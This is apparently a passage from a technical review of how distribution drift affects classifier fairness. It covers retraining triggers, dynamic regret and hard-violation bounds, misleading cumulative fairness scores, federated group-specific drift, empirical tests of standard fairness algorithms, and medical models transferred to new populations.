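Scheduled updates spend effort on drift that does no harm. A trigger based on the size of the drift has the same weakness, since unfairness did not rise steadily with drift in tests of standard fairness algorithms. Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DriftFair*, propose to retrain only when drift makes the classifier's known weak spots more common or its decisions less fair. Their method has three steps:

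1. Find the weak spots. The method sorts the classifier's predictions into correct positives, correct negatives, false positives and false negatives. It then trains a decision tree to predict which kind a record will produce. Branches full of errors describe low-accuracy regions, and the method marks a region as "unfairness-prone" if its description includes a sensitive attribute.
2. Test whether they have grown. The method compares the share of new records in these regions with the share in the training data. Drift is harmful if the share rises, or the fairness score falls, by more than a limit η.
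3. Retrain if the drift is harmful. The method creates synthetic records by starting from training records that the classifier treats fairly and moving toward ones that it treats unfairly. It adds these to the training data.

If unfairness-prone regions hold 4% of the training records and 10% of the new ones, their share has risen by 6 percentage points, and with η = 0.05 the lender would retrain. The lender could make this comparison before anyone repaid, because assigning a record to a region requires only the inputs and the sensitive attribute.

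The definition also leaves a gap, because drift counts as harmless if both changes stay within a smaller limit, δ, and a change between δ and η falls into neither category. More importantly, the method assumes covariate shift. If the link between files and repayment changes, the classifier may make new errors outside the regions found in the training data. The method can also overlook a region described only by a proxy that is much more common in one group, such as part-time work.

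Hulcelle and colleagues tested the method on shifts between populations, not over time. In the first test, they predicted whether US households owned or rented their homes in 2021, with California as the source and each of the other states as a target. In the second, they predicted reoffending from 1,881 COMPAS records, split so that the racial mix differed between source and target. Sex was the sensitive attribute in both tests. A score of 1 means perfect fairness. The "fair model" is a neural network that balances accuracy against the fairness measures.

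| Data and measure | Ordinary model | Fair model, before retraining | Fair model, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, accuracy | 0.798 | 0.821 | 0.821 |
| Census, equal opportunity | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| COMPAS trained for equal opportunity, accuracy | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| COMPAS trained for equal opportunity, equal opportunity | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| COMPAS trained for both criteria, accuracy | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
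| COMPAS trained for both criteria, demographic parity | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| COMPAS trained for both criteria, equal opportunity | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Retraining barely changed the fairness scores. On the census data, the equal-opportunity score rose from 0.989 to 0.990, with a standard deviation of 0.008. On COMPAS, no fairness score moved by more than 0.02, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.05 to 0.21. The paper concludes that the method preserves fairness, but the census test had hardly any unfairness between women and men to correct.

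The retraining trigger seems too sensitive. When Florida was the target, the method found harmful drift in a region of 3 records. After retraining, the unfairness-prone regions covered slightly more than 600 records. Across states, the average number of records in these regions rose from 13 to 608. Nearly all regions of false negatives disappeared, but the remaining regions of false positives were much larger. A minimum region size would prevent a lender from retraining in response to so few records.

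Some regions described recognizable groups. One contained 395 false positives among African-American families who lived in mobile homes, sold more than $1,000 of farm produce a year and received above-average public assistance. This region did not reappear after retraining. Such descriptions can help a developer see which people the errors affect, even if the overall score hardly changes. The paper does not compare the method with retraining after every drift, so it does not show how much work the trigger saves.

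### Regret and the wrong yardstick

Triggers and schedules are rules of thumb. Online learning is a branch of theory that instead proves limits on how badly a learner can do over a whole stream. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses a model with weights θₜ, then sees the new data and incurs a loss fₜ(θₜ). Regret compares its total loss with that of some alternative. The standard version, static regret, uses the best single model in hindsight:

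static regret = Σ fₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σ fₜ(θ).

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Under drift, though, even the best single model may be poor. Suppose model 1 makes errors on 10% of applicants in the first 50 rounds and on 30% in the next 50, while model 2 does the reverse. Each has a total loss of 0.10 × 50 + 0.30 × 50 = 20. A lender that uses model 1 throughout has no static regret, although switching to model 2 after round 50 would have halved its loss.

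Fairness constraints make the best fixed model a worse benchmark. Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025) point out in *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* that there may be no single choice that satisfies the constraints in every round, even if each round's constraints can be satisfied separately. Prevalence shift can easily cause this problem, because a useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of prevalences only in a special case, as Asiaee and Aryan proved. The only fixed models that satisfy parity in every round may be useless, such as one that refuses everyone, and matching their loss doesn't show that a classifier performs well.

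Dynamic regret replaces the fixed model with a sequence u₁, …, u_T that can change from round to round:

dynamic regret = Σ fₜ(θₜ) − Σ fₜ(uₜ).

In the example, the lender that keeps model 1 has a dynamic regret of 20 − 10 = 10 against the sequence that switches once. No learner can keep up with a sequence that changes arbitrarily in every round, so the guarantees depend on how much it changes. Bechavod and colleagues count the number of switches. Another measure is the path length,

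P_T = Σ ‖uₜ₊₁ − uₜ‖,

the total distance that the weights of the comparison model travel. It serves as a drift magnitude, expressed through the model instead of the data.

### Adding up violations

The learner must also limit unfairness over the stream. Let gₜ be the amount by which the fairness gap in round t exceeds the allowed limit, so gₜ is negative when the gap is below the limit. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) distinguishes three ways to add up these amounts. The paper deals with constraints in general, but the distinction matters for fairness. Suppose gₜ alternates between −0.1 and +0.1 for 100 rounds.

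| Measure | Calculation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Final total | Sum over all rounds, or zero if negative | 0 |
| Largest total over consecutive rounds | Highest sum over any unbroken run of rounds | 0.1 |
| Hard violation | Sum of the positive values only | 5 |

The first two measures let a good round make up for a bad one. Aggarwal recommends the second for resources that can balance out, such as energy drawn from a battery. But a person unfairly refused a loan in March gains nothing from a smaller gap in April, so hard violation is the natural measure for fairness.

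### One guarantee in full

Zhao, Mi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fair Disentangled Online Learning for Changing Environments*, prove a guarantee for both dynamic regret and hard violation. In their model, an encoder turns each file into a representation that should mean the same in every environment, and a classifier predicts from that representation. In the comparison sequence, the encoder may change every round, but the classifier is the best fixed one in hindsight.

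The theorem requires the following conditions:

- The set of permitted weights is convex and closed, contains zero and has a limited diameter.
- The loss and the fairness function are both convex in the weights.
- Differences in loss and values of the fairness function stay within a fixed bound, and the gradients of both functions have length at most G.
- The step size for the weights is η₁ = a/√T, and the step size for the fairness penalty is η₂ = b/√η₁, where a > 0 and 0 < b < 1/(√2 × G).

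Under these conditions,

regret = O(√(T × (1 + P_T))) and Σ max(gₜ, 0) = O(√T).

The notation O(·) means "at most a constant times". The second bound implies that the average violation per round is at most a constant divided by √T, so running four times as many rounds halves this limit. The first bound grows with drift. Ignoring the constant, the bound over 100 rounds is 10 if the comparison model never changes, 20 if its path length is 3, and 100 if its path length is 99. In the last case the bound is as large as the number of rounds, so the average regret need not shrink.

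To use this result, a lender must know the number of rounds, T, in advance, because the step sizes depend on it. The fairness function uses a linear approximation based on the model's scores, so it does not directly limit the gap in yes-or-no decisions. The violation also counts only positive values of a signed gap. If the function measures how far men's scores exceed women's, any amount of discrimination against men counts as zero. Adding a second constraint with the groups reversed would fix this, and that constraint would also be convex for a linear model.

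The method behind the theorem, FairDolce, also assumes that there is no concept drift. After each step, it updates the weight λ on the fairness penalty by

λ ← max(λ + η₂ × (measured unfairness − margin), 0).

The penalty therefore grows while unfairness exceeds the margin and shrinks once it falls below.

Zhao and colleagues tested FairDolce on four streams. One held records of New York police stops from 2011, in 15 batches from five boroughs. Another held German credit records, in which they created drift by reversing the sign of every non-sensitive input in the middle third. FairDolce was the most accurate of seven methods and had the best fairness scores overall. By the end of each stream, the acceptance rate of the group accepted less often was more than 80% of the other group's.

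These results do not test the theorem. The experiments used neural networks, whose loss is not convex, and the streams had only 6 to 18 batches, too few for a bound with an unspecified constant to be very informative.

### When the gap itself is uncertain

Guarantees of this kind usually assume that the learner knows the constraint's exact value after each round. A lender has only an estimate based on that week's applicants, and Aggarwal shows that this difference can be decisive.

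Suppose the limit on the gap is 0.05 and the measured gap jumps at random between 0 and 0.10. The true gap might be 0.05 in every round, with a measurement error of 0.05 either way. Or the measurements might be exact, and the true gap might exceed the limit in half of the rounds. The lender can't tell which, because it sees the same numbers in both cases. Tightening the constraint would reduce accuracy unnecessarily in the first case, and leaving it unchanged would treat people unfairly in the second.

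Aggarwal uses this kind of example to prove that if the learner does not know the distribution of the measurement error, no algorithm can make both the average regret and the average hard violation shrink to zero in the worst case. This holds even though regret is measured against the easier benchmark, a fixed choice that satisfies the constraint in every round. With exact measurements, existing algorithms achieve both, with regret of order √T and hard violation of order √T × log T.

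For small errors, the proven minimum loss is proportional to the size of the error. Larger batches therefore help, but waiting for them delays the response to drift.

An algorithm can control the largest total over consecutive rounds despite noise. Aggarwal's own algorithm keeps this measure to the order of √(T × log T) and regret to √T. The algorithm relies on good rounds offsetting bad ones, which is also why the measure is unsuitable for individual applicants.

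### Fairness scores that hide a reversal

The same offsetting occurs when researchers evaluate a stream classifier with a cumulative score, which combines all decisions since the stream began. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply in each of two periods.

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Gap, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 600 | 400 | 0.20 |
| Second period | 400 | 600 | −0.20 |
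| Both periods together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 0 |

The cumulative gap is zero, although the classifier discriminated in both periods. Averaging the size of the gap over the two periods gives 0.20.

A cumulative score can also show discrimination where there was none. Suppose the classifier accepts 60% of both groups in the first period and 40% of both in the second. If 800 men and 200 women apply in the first period, and 200 men and 800 women apply in the second, the overall acceptance rates are 56% for men and 44% for women. The cumulative gap is 12 percentage points, even though the two groups had equal rates in each period.

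Lammers, Hinder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Drift-Aware Evaluation of Fair Stream Learning* that cumulative scores are standard in this field but can mislead. An alternative is to split the stream into windows of equal length and average their scores, but the result depends on the length. In a window of 250 people, divided equally between two groups with acceptance rates of 0.5, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.05. A longer window reduces this error but may contain a reversal of the gap. On one stream of student records, changing the window length and overlap moved the parity score between about 0.055 and 0.08, and the equal-opportunity score between about 0.02 and 0.09. A developer could therefore choose the settings that made the classifier look fairest.

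The remedy is to split the stream where the data change. An algorithm searches for points where the joint distribution of labels and sensitive attributes shifts, and another rule decides how many of these points to keep. This makes each segment as long as possible without mixing different conditions. The evaluator then calculates the fairness gap within each segment and averages the results over time.

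Lammers and colleagues tested this on versions of the Adult and student datasets into which they had inserted two to four changes. The table gives demographic parity gaps in percentage points.

| Stream | Whole stream | Detected segments | True segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender switch | 3.12 | 28.42 | 28.43 |
| Debiasing | 0.19 | 3.49 | 3.53 |
| Boy support | 1.04 | 1.04 | 2.07 |
| Adjusted grades | 0.74 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

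In the gender-switch stream, the cumulative score understated the gap by about nine tenths. In three of the four streams, scores from the detected segments were nearly the same as scores from the true segments. In the "boy support" stream, the drift was too weak for the detector to find, so the score equaled the cumulative score, which was half the correct value.

Asking for too many segments had little effect on the long Adult stream but a strong effect on a shorter student stream, where each segment was small. Lammers and colleagues leave gradual changes to future work. The detector also does not use the classifier's decisions. If an update to the classifier reversed the direction of discrimination while the labels and groups stayed the same, the reversal would not trigger a new segment. A lender could avoid this by also splitting the stream at every update.

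### Drift in one group at some sites

A model can also be fair on average across places but unfair in some of them. In federated learning, several sites, such as hospitals or bank branches, train a shared model without exchanging records. Each site trains on its own data and sends the resulting weights to a server, which averages them.

*Unveiling Group-Specific Distributed Concept Drift* (Salazar, Gama and colleagues, 2024) studies concept drift that affects only one group and reaches different sites at different times. For example, a new drug might cause side effects in older patients, but only in the hospitals that prescribe it.

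A site that monitors its overall error may miss such a change. Suppose group B is one tenth the size of group A and the error rate is 10% in both groups. If group B's error triples to 30%, the site's overall error rises only from 10% to 11.8%.

The FairFedDrift method keeps several shared models and tracks each group's loss separately. Each site chooses the model with the lowest sum of group losses, as long as no group's loss has risen by more than a set amount since the previous step. If every model fails this test, the site starts a new one. The server later merges models that perform similarly on each other's data, so sites with the same drift can train a model together. An earlier method, FedDrift, works similarly but uses only the overall loss.

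Salazar and colleagues created drift at ten sites by changing the labels of one group. In images of digits, for instance, they swapped the labels 0 and 1 only for images with inverted colors. In the Adult data, one of the changes gave every non-white man a positive label. These are the results when the affected group was one tenth the size of the other. Each figure is a ratio between the groups, where 1 means equality.

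| Data and measure | Single shared model | FedDrift | FairFedDrift | True drift known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, accuracy | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Clothing images, accuracy | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Adult, accuracy | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Adult, true positive rate | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Adult, positive predictive value | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

On the images, FairFedDrift was clearly fairer than the alternatives and came close to a method given the location of the drift. Its overall accuracy was within about one point of the single shared model's. The Adult results were mixed. FedDrift had a better ratio of true positive rates than FairFedDrift, although the standard deviation was about 0.15 for both. Monitoring each group also requires enough labelled records from the smaller group at every site, or chance variation in its loss will look like drift.

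Other work on federated learning adapts to drift without separating the groups. *Fed-ADE* (2026) sets each site's learning rate from an estimate of how far its data have shifted. Its dynamic regret is of order S^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where S measures the cumulative shift. This guarantee limits the extra prediction loss that drift causes, but that loss can remain small while errors in a minority group rise sharply.

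## Tests of standard fairness algorithms under measured drift

Standard fairness algorithms, which developers can download in free toolkits, balance outcomes on the source data without anticipating later changes, unlike most of the methods covered so far. In *Is It Still Fair?*, Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2025) tested how well seven of these algorithms preserve fairness when the inputs drift. They also tested whether the size of the drift predicts the size of the fairness gap, which matters for any method that bases its correction on a drift score.

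### The algorithms, data and runs

The study began with four ordinary algorithms: logistic regression, a support vector machine, and two that combine many decision trees, random forest and XGBoost. It then added the fairness algorithms.

| Fairness algorithm | Acts on | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Training data | Removes inputs closely linked to group membership |
| Reweighing | Training data | Weights records so that label and group are unrelated |
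| Disparate Impact Remover | Training data | Edits inputs so that groups have similar distributions |
| Prejudice Remover | Training | Adds a penalty when predictions depend on group membership |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | Adds a penalty when a second network can guess a person's group from the predictions |
| Equalized odds | Decisions | Changes some decisions to equalize true and false positive rates |
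| Calibrated equalized odds | Decisions | Equalizes an error rate while keeping scores calibrated |

The five fairness algorithms that act on training data or decisions work with any classifier. Pairing each with the four ordinary classifiers gives 20 models. Prejudice Remover and adversarial debiasing have their own classifiers, so they add one model each, for a total of 22.

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Groups | Source | Targets |
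|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NWF course | 1,427 | Pass or fail | Citizenship | 2015–16 | 2017–19 and 2020 |
| ITF course | 1,246 | Pass or fail | Citizenship | 2015–16 | 2017–19 and 2020 |
| Bank fraud | 319,672 | Fraud or not | Age | Months 0–2 | Month 6 and month 7 |
| Adult census | 45,063 | Income above $50,000 | Sex | Original data | Two artificial drifts |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Reoffending within two years | Race | Original data | Two artificial drifts |

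NWF and ITF are code names for two compulsory courses at an Australian university, and the inputs include students' activity on an online learning platform. The last period falls during the COVID-19 pandemic. The paper's text puts 2017 in the first NWF period, but its table puts it in the second. The bank data are synthetic records that imitate a real fraud-detection dataset.

Deho and colleagues measured performance without drift by repeating five-fold cross-validation 40 times on the source data, for 200 runs. Each run used four fifths of the records for training and the rest for testing. To measure performance under drift, they trained each model on 200 bootstrap samples (random draws with replacement from the source data) and tested it on both target periods. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original records, some more than once, so a small part of any difference between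 the two sets of runs may not come from drift.

They scored every model on three measures of predictive performance and ten of fairness. Seven of the fairness measures compare groups on quantities such as acceptance rate, true positive rate, positive predictive value and overall error rate. The other three concern individuals, for example whether similar people get the same prediction.

### Differential covariate drift

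Inputs can drift further in one group than in another. During the pandemic, for example, the online activity of international students might have changed more than that of domestic students. Deho and colleagues call the difference "differential covariate drift". For each input, they calculate the Jensen-Shannon distance between source and target separately for each group:

differential drift = distance in one group − distance in the other.

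They average this over the six inputs that matter most to the models' predictions, once keeping the plus and minus signs and once ignoring them. Their version of the distance runs from 0 to 1, and they treat 0.1 or more as significant drift. They take this threshold from a study by a drift-monitoring company and acknowledge that none is generally accepted.

### No algorithm stayed fair throughout

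None of the fairness algorithms kept both its accuracy and its fairness across all datasets and measures. Their rankings also changed over time. On the ITF course, Disparate Impact Remover with XGBoost had the largest demographic parity gap in its comparison group on the source data and in the next period, but the smallest in 2020. A developer choosing by the source-data gap would therefore have rejected the model that was later the fairest by this measure.

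Fairness also depended on the classifier. On the bank data, Disparate Impact Remover gave the fairest results with XGBoost and the least fair with a random forest. The random forest was biased against the historically disadvantaged group, while a support vector machine trained on the same edited data favored it.

Prejudice Remover was the most stable of the seven algorithms. On the bank data, it kept the equalized-odds gap near zero in all three periods and lost little accuracy. But those data were a weak test, because the four most important inputs showed no significant drift and the largest differential drift was about 0.03. Prevalence was also the same in both groups, so demographic parity and equalized odds did not conflict. Deho and colleagues report that Prejudice Remover was relatively robust on the other datasets too, but not consistently.

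### Did more drift bring more unfairness?

The clearest example comes from the NWF course. These are the results for Disparate Impact Remover with XGBoost.

| | Before the pandemic | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential drift, without signs | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference in overall error rate | −0.06 | 0.07 |

Differential drift rose by a third, but the equalized-odds gap shrank. The difference in error rates changed sign, although the disadvantaged group's inputs had drifted more than the other group's in both periods. Deho and colleagues interpret the positive value as bias in the disadvantaged group's favor, but by their own formula it means that this group had more errors. The direction of bias reverses under either interpretation. They report similar results for other models, measures and datasets, and conclude that the size and direction of drift are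 "not correlated" with the size and direction of unfairness.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The paper plots each gap against differential drift and gives the slope of a line from the origin to each point, but it gives no correlation coefficient. A line from the origin implies that a model has no gap without drift, but a model can be unfair on its source data. The change in the gap since training would be a better measure. The study also has only ten amounts of drift, two per dataset, and four of the ten are artificial.

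Chance could explain the fall in the true positive rate gap from 0.07 to 0.05 in the NWF example. Suppose the 2020 data contain 475 students, half in each group, and 80% pass. If a model's true positive rate is 0.80 in both groups, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.04, twice the size of the fall. The 200 runs do not remove this error, because every run tests the model on the same students.

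Small samples also inflate the drift measure. Suppose an analyst sorts an input into ten bins and its distribution has not changed. The Jensen-Shannon distance will still average about 0.25 between two samples of 50 people and about 0.09 between two samples of 400. If one group had 50 members in each period and the other had 400, chance alone would produce a differential drift of about 0.16, as large as the one in the course data before the pandemic.

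Deho and colleagues also conclude that significant drift in important inputs, together with high differential drift, is likely to increase unfairness. They contrast the NWF course, where differential drift reached 0.20 and one fairness gap reached 0.28, with the bank data, where both were small. Drift may well have caused some of that contrast. But chance inflates both numbers more in a dataset of 1,427 students than in one of 319,672 bank records, so the two datasets would differ somewhat even if drift had no effect on fairness.

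Deho and colleagues created the artificial drifts by increasing each of the most important inputs by an amount based on its average, up to about three times that average. The paper describes no matching change to the labels. Suppose the average defendant has three prior offenses and the procedure adds three to the file of someone who has two. The file now shows five, but the recorded outcome is still that of a person with two. The chance that a defendant with a given file reoffends has therefore changed, which is concept drift, although the study assumes covariate shift throughout.

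### Why distance does not determine the gap

Even with perfect data, differential drift could not predict the fairness gap, because it does not measure the direction in which each group moved. Suppose a lender approves middle and high earners, and each group starts with 40% low, 20% middle and 40% high earners. A group becomes richer if 20% of its members move from the low band to the high one, and poorer if 20% move the other way. In both cases, the Jensen-Shannon distance from the starting distribution is 0.20.

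| Change in incomes | Differential drift | Acceptance rate, A | Acceptance rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B becomes richer | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20, favoring B |
| B becomes poorer | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20, favoring A |
| B's middle earners all become high earners | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Both become richer | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A becomes richer, B poorer | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40, favoring A |

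The gap stays at zero under the largest differential drift because the lender approves both bands. When the two groups move equally far in opposite directions, differential drift is zero but the gap is at its largest. If the lender's classifier had started with a gap in group A's favor, the first change could also have made it fairer.

These results don't contradict the theorems that bound the fairness gap by the size of the shift, such as those of Chen and colleagues. The theorems limit how large the gap can get, and although more drift raises that limit, the gap itself can still fall. Pinsker's inequality gives a similar limit based on the Jensen-Shannon distance. The acceptance rate of an unchanged classifier can move by at most about 1.18 times the distance between a group's old and new files. With a distance of 0.20 in each group, the parity gap can grow by at most 0.47. In the table,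 the cases where both groups move that far produce gaps of 0 and 0.40, both below the limit.

The ceiling also depends on the sum of the two groups' distances, whereas differential drift is the difference between them. When both groups drift a long way, the ceiling is high even if differential drift is zero. A developer also cannot calculate the ceiling from the study's averages, because it requires the distance between complete files, and distances for single inputs miss changes in how inputs combine. For example, high incomes could move from older applicants to younger ones while the distributions of age and income each stayed the same.

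### Two earlier studies and the level of drift

Deho and colleagues note that drift in their data was sometimes gradual and sometimes sudden. They object that two earlier studies "assume the same level of drift" and so treat its effect on fairness as uniform.

Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) compared fair classifiers on several criteria, including robustness to errors in the data, in *Through the Data Management Lens*. They swapped the values of some columns, rescaled others, and filled in missing values, introducing these errors at random but unequally across demographic groups. Algorithms that adjust the finished model's decisions held up better than those that change the training data or the training itself.

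Deho and colleagues say the study used a single level of error. If so, it could compare algorithms at that level but not show how unfairness changes as the level rises. Errors in records also differ from ordinary drift, in which the records are accurate and the population changes. This may be one reason Islam and colleagues favored post-processing while Deho and colleagues found Prejudice Remover, which acts during training, more stable.

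In *Context matters for fairness*, Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022) tested models outside the places where they were trained and measured how much the data differed, which varied from place to place. They used 2019 census survey data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, comparing white people with black people and with everyone else. They trained a linear model on each US state and on Puerto Rico, then tested it on the other 50 datasets. They also trained a national model, leaving out data from the state where they tested it.

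The national model generally had smaller fairness gaps than the local ones. Reweighing the data and adding Prejudice Remover reduced the gaps overall, but not everywhere. Even with both methods, the national model had large gaps between black and white people in several states, including Missouri, Montana and Indiana. The model trained in Puerto Rico had small gaps in false negative rates because it missed almost everyone in the minority groups who earned more than $50,000. Only 12% of workers in its training data earned that much.

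Ghodsi and colleagues measured how far apart the states were using the maximum mean discrepancy, which in the version they chose is the distance between the average inputs of two datasets. They added up each state's distances to all the others and reported three examples. The equalized-odds gap here is the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates.

| State | Total distance from other states | Equalized-odds gap |
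|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 1.81 (the smallest) | 0.35 |
| Idaho | 3.00 (the median) | 0.17 |
| Massachusetts | 17.72 (the largest) | 0.30 |

The average inputs in Massachusetts were almost ten times as far from those in the other states as North Carolina's were, but Massachusetts had a slightly smaller gap. Ghodsi and colleagues still conclude that similarity to the training data helps explain performance. In their plot of the national model, most states with small gaps had both inputs close to the national average and a share of high earners not far below the national share. So the share of positive labels may matter as well as the distance between inputs. Their distance measure ignores labels. It also compares only averages, so it would not detect a rise in a state's income inequality that left the mean unchanged.

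### When the link between inputs and labels changes

The drift measure used by Deho and colleagues does not use labels either. They assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, which is doubtful for a course taught before and during the pandemic. A student who rarely logged in before 2020 may have been attending lectures in person, while one who rarely logged in during 2020 may have stopped studying. If the relation changed more for one group, the fairness gap could widen without increasing the measured drift.

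A much larger study of students suggests that this kind of change matters more. *When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used records of 1.3 million students who entered 23 US community colleges between 2010 and 2021 to predict whether a student would return for a second year. For each college, the researchers trained models on a growing window of earlier years and tested them on the 2021 entrants. As the window grew, the training data became older and less like the test data.

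They measured fairness using the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC gap is the largest difference in AUC between any two of four groups defined by sex and underrepresented-minority status. They also estimated covariate shift and concept drift for each group. To estimate concept drift, they compared the outcomes of students with similar files in the training and test data, then subtracted the part of the difference that covariate shift could explain.

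| Difference between groups in | Change in AUC gap for each 0.1 increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Concept drift | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Covariate shift | 0.0006 | 0.916 |

A simulation with 50 periods of 5,000 records showed the same pattern. When the link between inputs and labels changed in only one group, that group's AUC fell as the training window grew. The other group's AUC rose because the older data made the shared model fit that group better. When only the inputs changed, the AUC gap between the groups stayed about the same.

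In the simulation, Yao and colleagues defined groups by two attributes, such as sex and race, and let concept drift affect one category of each. For people who belonged to both affected categories, the disparity could shrink when the two drifts went in the same direction and grow when they went in opposite directions.

The p-values probably overstate the certainty of the college results, since the training windows overlap and each college has a single test year. AUC measures how well a model ranks people, not whom it accepts. In the lending example, covariate shift opened a gap of 0.40 in acceptance rates, which might not have shown up as a gap in AUC. The study gives good reason to watch for concept drift, but it does not show that covariate shift is harmless to demographic parity or equalized odds.

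*When the Past != The Future* (Deho, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also studied models that predict students' results, but reached the opposite conclusion to the 2025 comparison. It found "a directly proportional relationship" between drift and unfairness, with covariate drift having more effect than a change in the share of positive labels. Both results are possible because drift can widen or narrow the gap between groups. If most of the changes in a dataset widen the gap, drift and unfairness will rise together, but in another dataset they may not. The census results in *Retiring Adult*, where fairness was stable over time but unpredictable between states, are also evidence against a single rule.

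### Sizing a correction to a drift score

A method that scaled its correction to a generic drift score would often correct the wrong amount. If a lender tightened its fairness constraint in proportion to differential drift, it would respond the same way whether group B had become richer or poorer. It would do nothing when A became richer and B poorer, the change that opened the largest gap. Adding the two groups' distances would detect that case, but it would also trigger a correction when both groups became richer and parity still held.

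Drift monitoring in general has the same weakness. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) points out that some shifts are benign and a change in the inputs may not make a model worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) notes that much research on detecting shifts is not aimed at finding the ones that change performance. That paper's method, SHIFT, tests for differences in performance. A developer can use it to compare two demographic groups by treating one as the source and the other as the target.

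A useful score must keep the direction of each group's change and connect it to the chosen criterion. Asiaee and Aryan's forecast of the parity gap does this under prevalence shift. The retraining trigger of Hulcelle and colleagues depends on signs of harm, not on drift alone.

A generic drift score can still serve as an alarm that prompts a developer to check the fairness gap itself, because it is easy to compute and needs no labels. Deho and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring but warn that a developer who wrongly blames differential drift for unfairness may correct the drift and leave the unfairness in place.

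All seven algorithms that Deho and colleagues tested learned from source data, received no updates, and did not estimate the shift. The experiments therefore do not show whether methods that adapt to drift would do better. Deho and colleagues plan to test such methods in later work, including the one by Rezaei and colleagues that trains against the worst plausible labels.

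## Evidence from medicine, credit and deployed models

Most of the experiments so far created a shift by resampling or editing records, so the researchers decided in advance what would stay the same. A hospital or a lender has no such control over its data, and several things may change at once. Much of the evidence on real shifts comes from medicine.

### Two medical models in new populations

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested two models on patients who differed from those in the training data.

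The first model identifies skin conditions from photographs and patient information. The researchers trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states, then tested it on 1,924 other US cases and 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the US cases and 12.86 points on the Colombian cases.

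The second model uses records from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay will last more than three days. The data came from one US hospital between 2001 and 2012, with 17,641 patients in general medical, surgical and trauma units as the source and 10,442 patients in two cardiac units as the target. The accuracy gap between women and men grew from 1 point in the source to 2.7 points in the target. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, so an audit of gap size alone would have missed that the model served people aged 45 to 64 worse than other ages in the general units and better in the cardiac units.

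The researchers chose which units to treat as source and target, but the differences between the patients were real. Both tests compare places, so they show that fairness can fail to transfer to a new site, but they don't show how it changes over the years at one site.

### Testing which parts of the data changed

To find out why fairness had failed to transfer, Schrouff and colleagues designed a test that examines each variable separately. It starts from an assumed causal graph. In the graph for the skin model, age and sex affect which conditions people have, and all three affect the photographs. For each variable, the test reweights the records so that the variable's causes have the same distribution in the source and target datasets. It then compares the variable's weighted averages between the two, repeating the comparison on many random samples.

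If the averages still differ significantly, the new setting affects the variable directly. The Colombian patients were older (median age 44, compared with 40), so conditions of old age would be more common there even if each age group were equally healthy. But 3 of the 27 condition categories still differed in frequency after weighting for age and sex. The photographs also differed between the two countries for patients of the same age, sex and condition. Among older women with one particular diagnosis, the median number of photographs was three in the US and five in Colombia. The Colombian data therefore differed in group proportions, in prevalence and in the inputs typical of each label.

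In the intensive-care data, the test found direct changes in age, sex, other illnesses and treatments. It found no significant further change in laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay. Schrouff and colleagues identify the reason for admission, which was not available to the model, as a likely common cause.

The test raised false alarms about 5% of the time on random halves of the same data, as intended. It also detected deliberately introduced shifts. But it compares only averages and can miss changes in small samples, so a negative result does not prove that a variable is stable. The results also depend on the assumed graph.

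### Why compound shifts defeat methods built for one kind

An unchanged classifier keeps the same demographic parity gap if the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same. It keeps the same equalized-odds gap if the distribution of inputs for each label within each group stays the same. The Colombian data underwent a compound shift and met neither condition.

Methods that repair fairness also need something to stay the same. Suppose a recession lowers prevalence in group B from 0.30 to 0.20 and weakens the credit files of those who still repay. The classifier's true positive rate for the group falls from 0.80 to 0.65, while its false positive rate stays at 0.20. The group's acceptance rate is now 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.29.

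A lender that assumed a pure prevalence shift would underestimate the new prevalence as (0.29 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.15. It would also expect equal opportunity to hold, although there is now a gap of 0.15. Reweighting old records to match the new files would not help, because the old labels no longer reliably indicate who repays. Only 45% of the group's approved applicants now repay, down from 63%.

*Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists 26 methods in its comparison table, 19 of which address a single type of shift. One approach to combined shifts keeps only the inputs that satisfy the conditions for fairness to transfer, but in the intensive-care case this would leave no inputs.

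Correcting for unfairness using only the source data can make results on the target data worse. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the intensive-care model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups.

| Gap between age groups | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | similar to cardiac units | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
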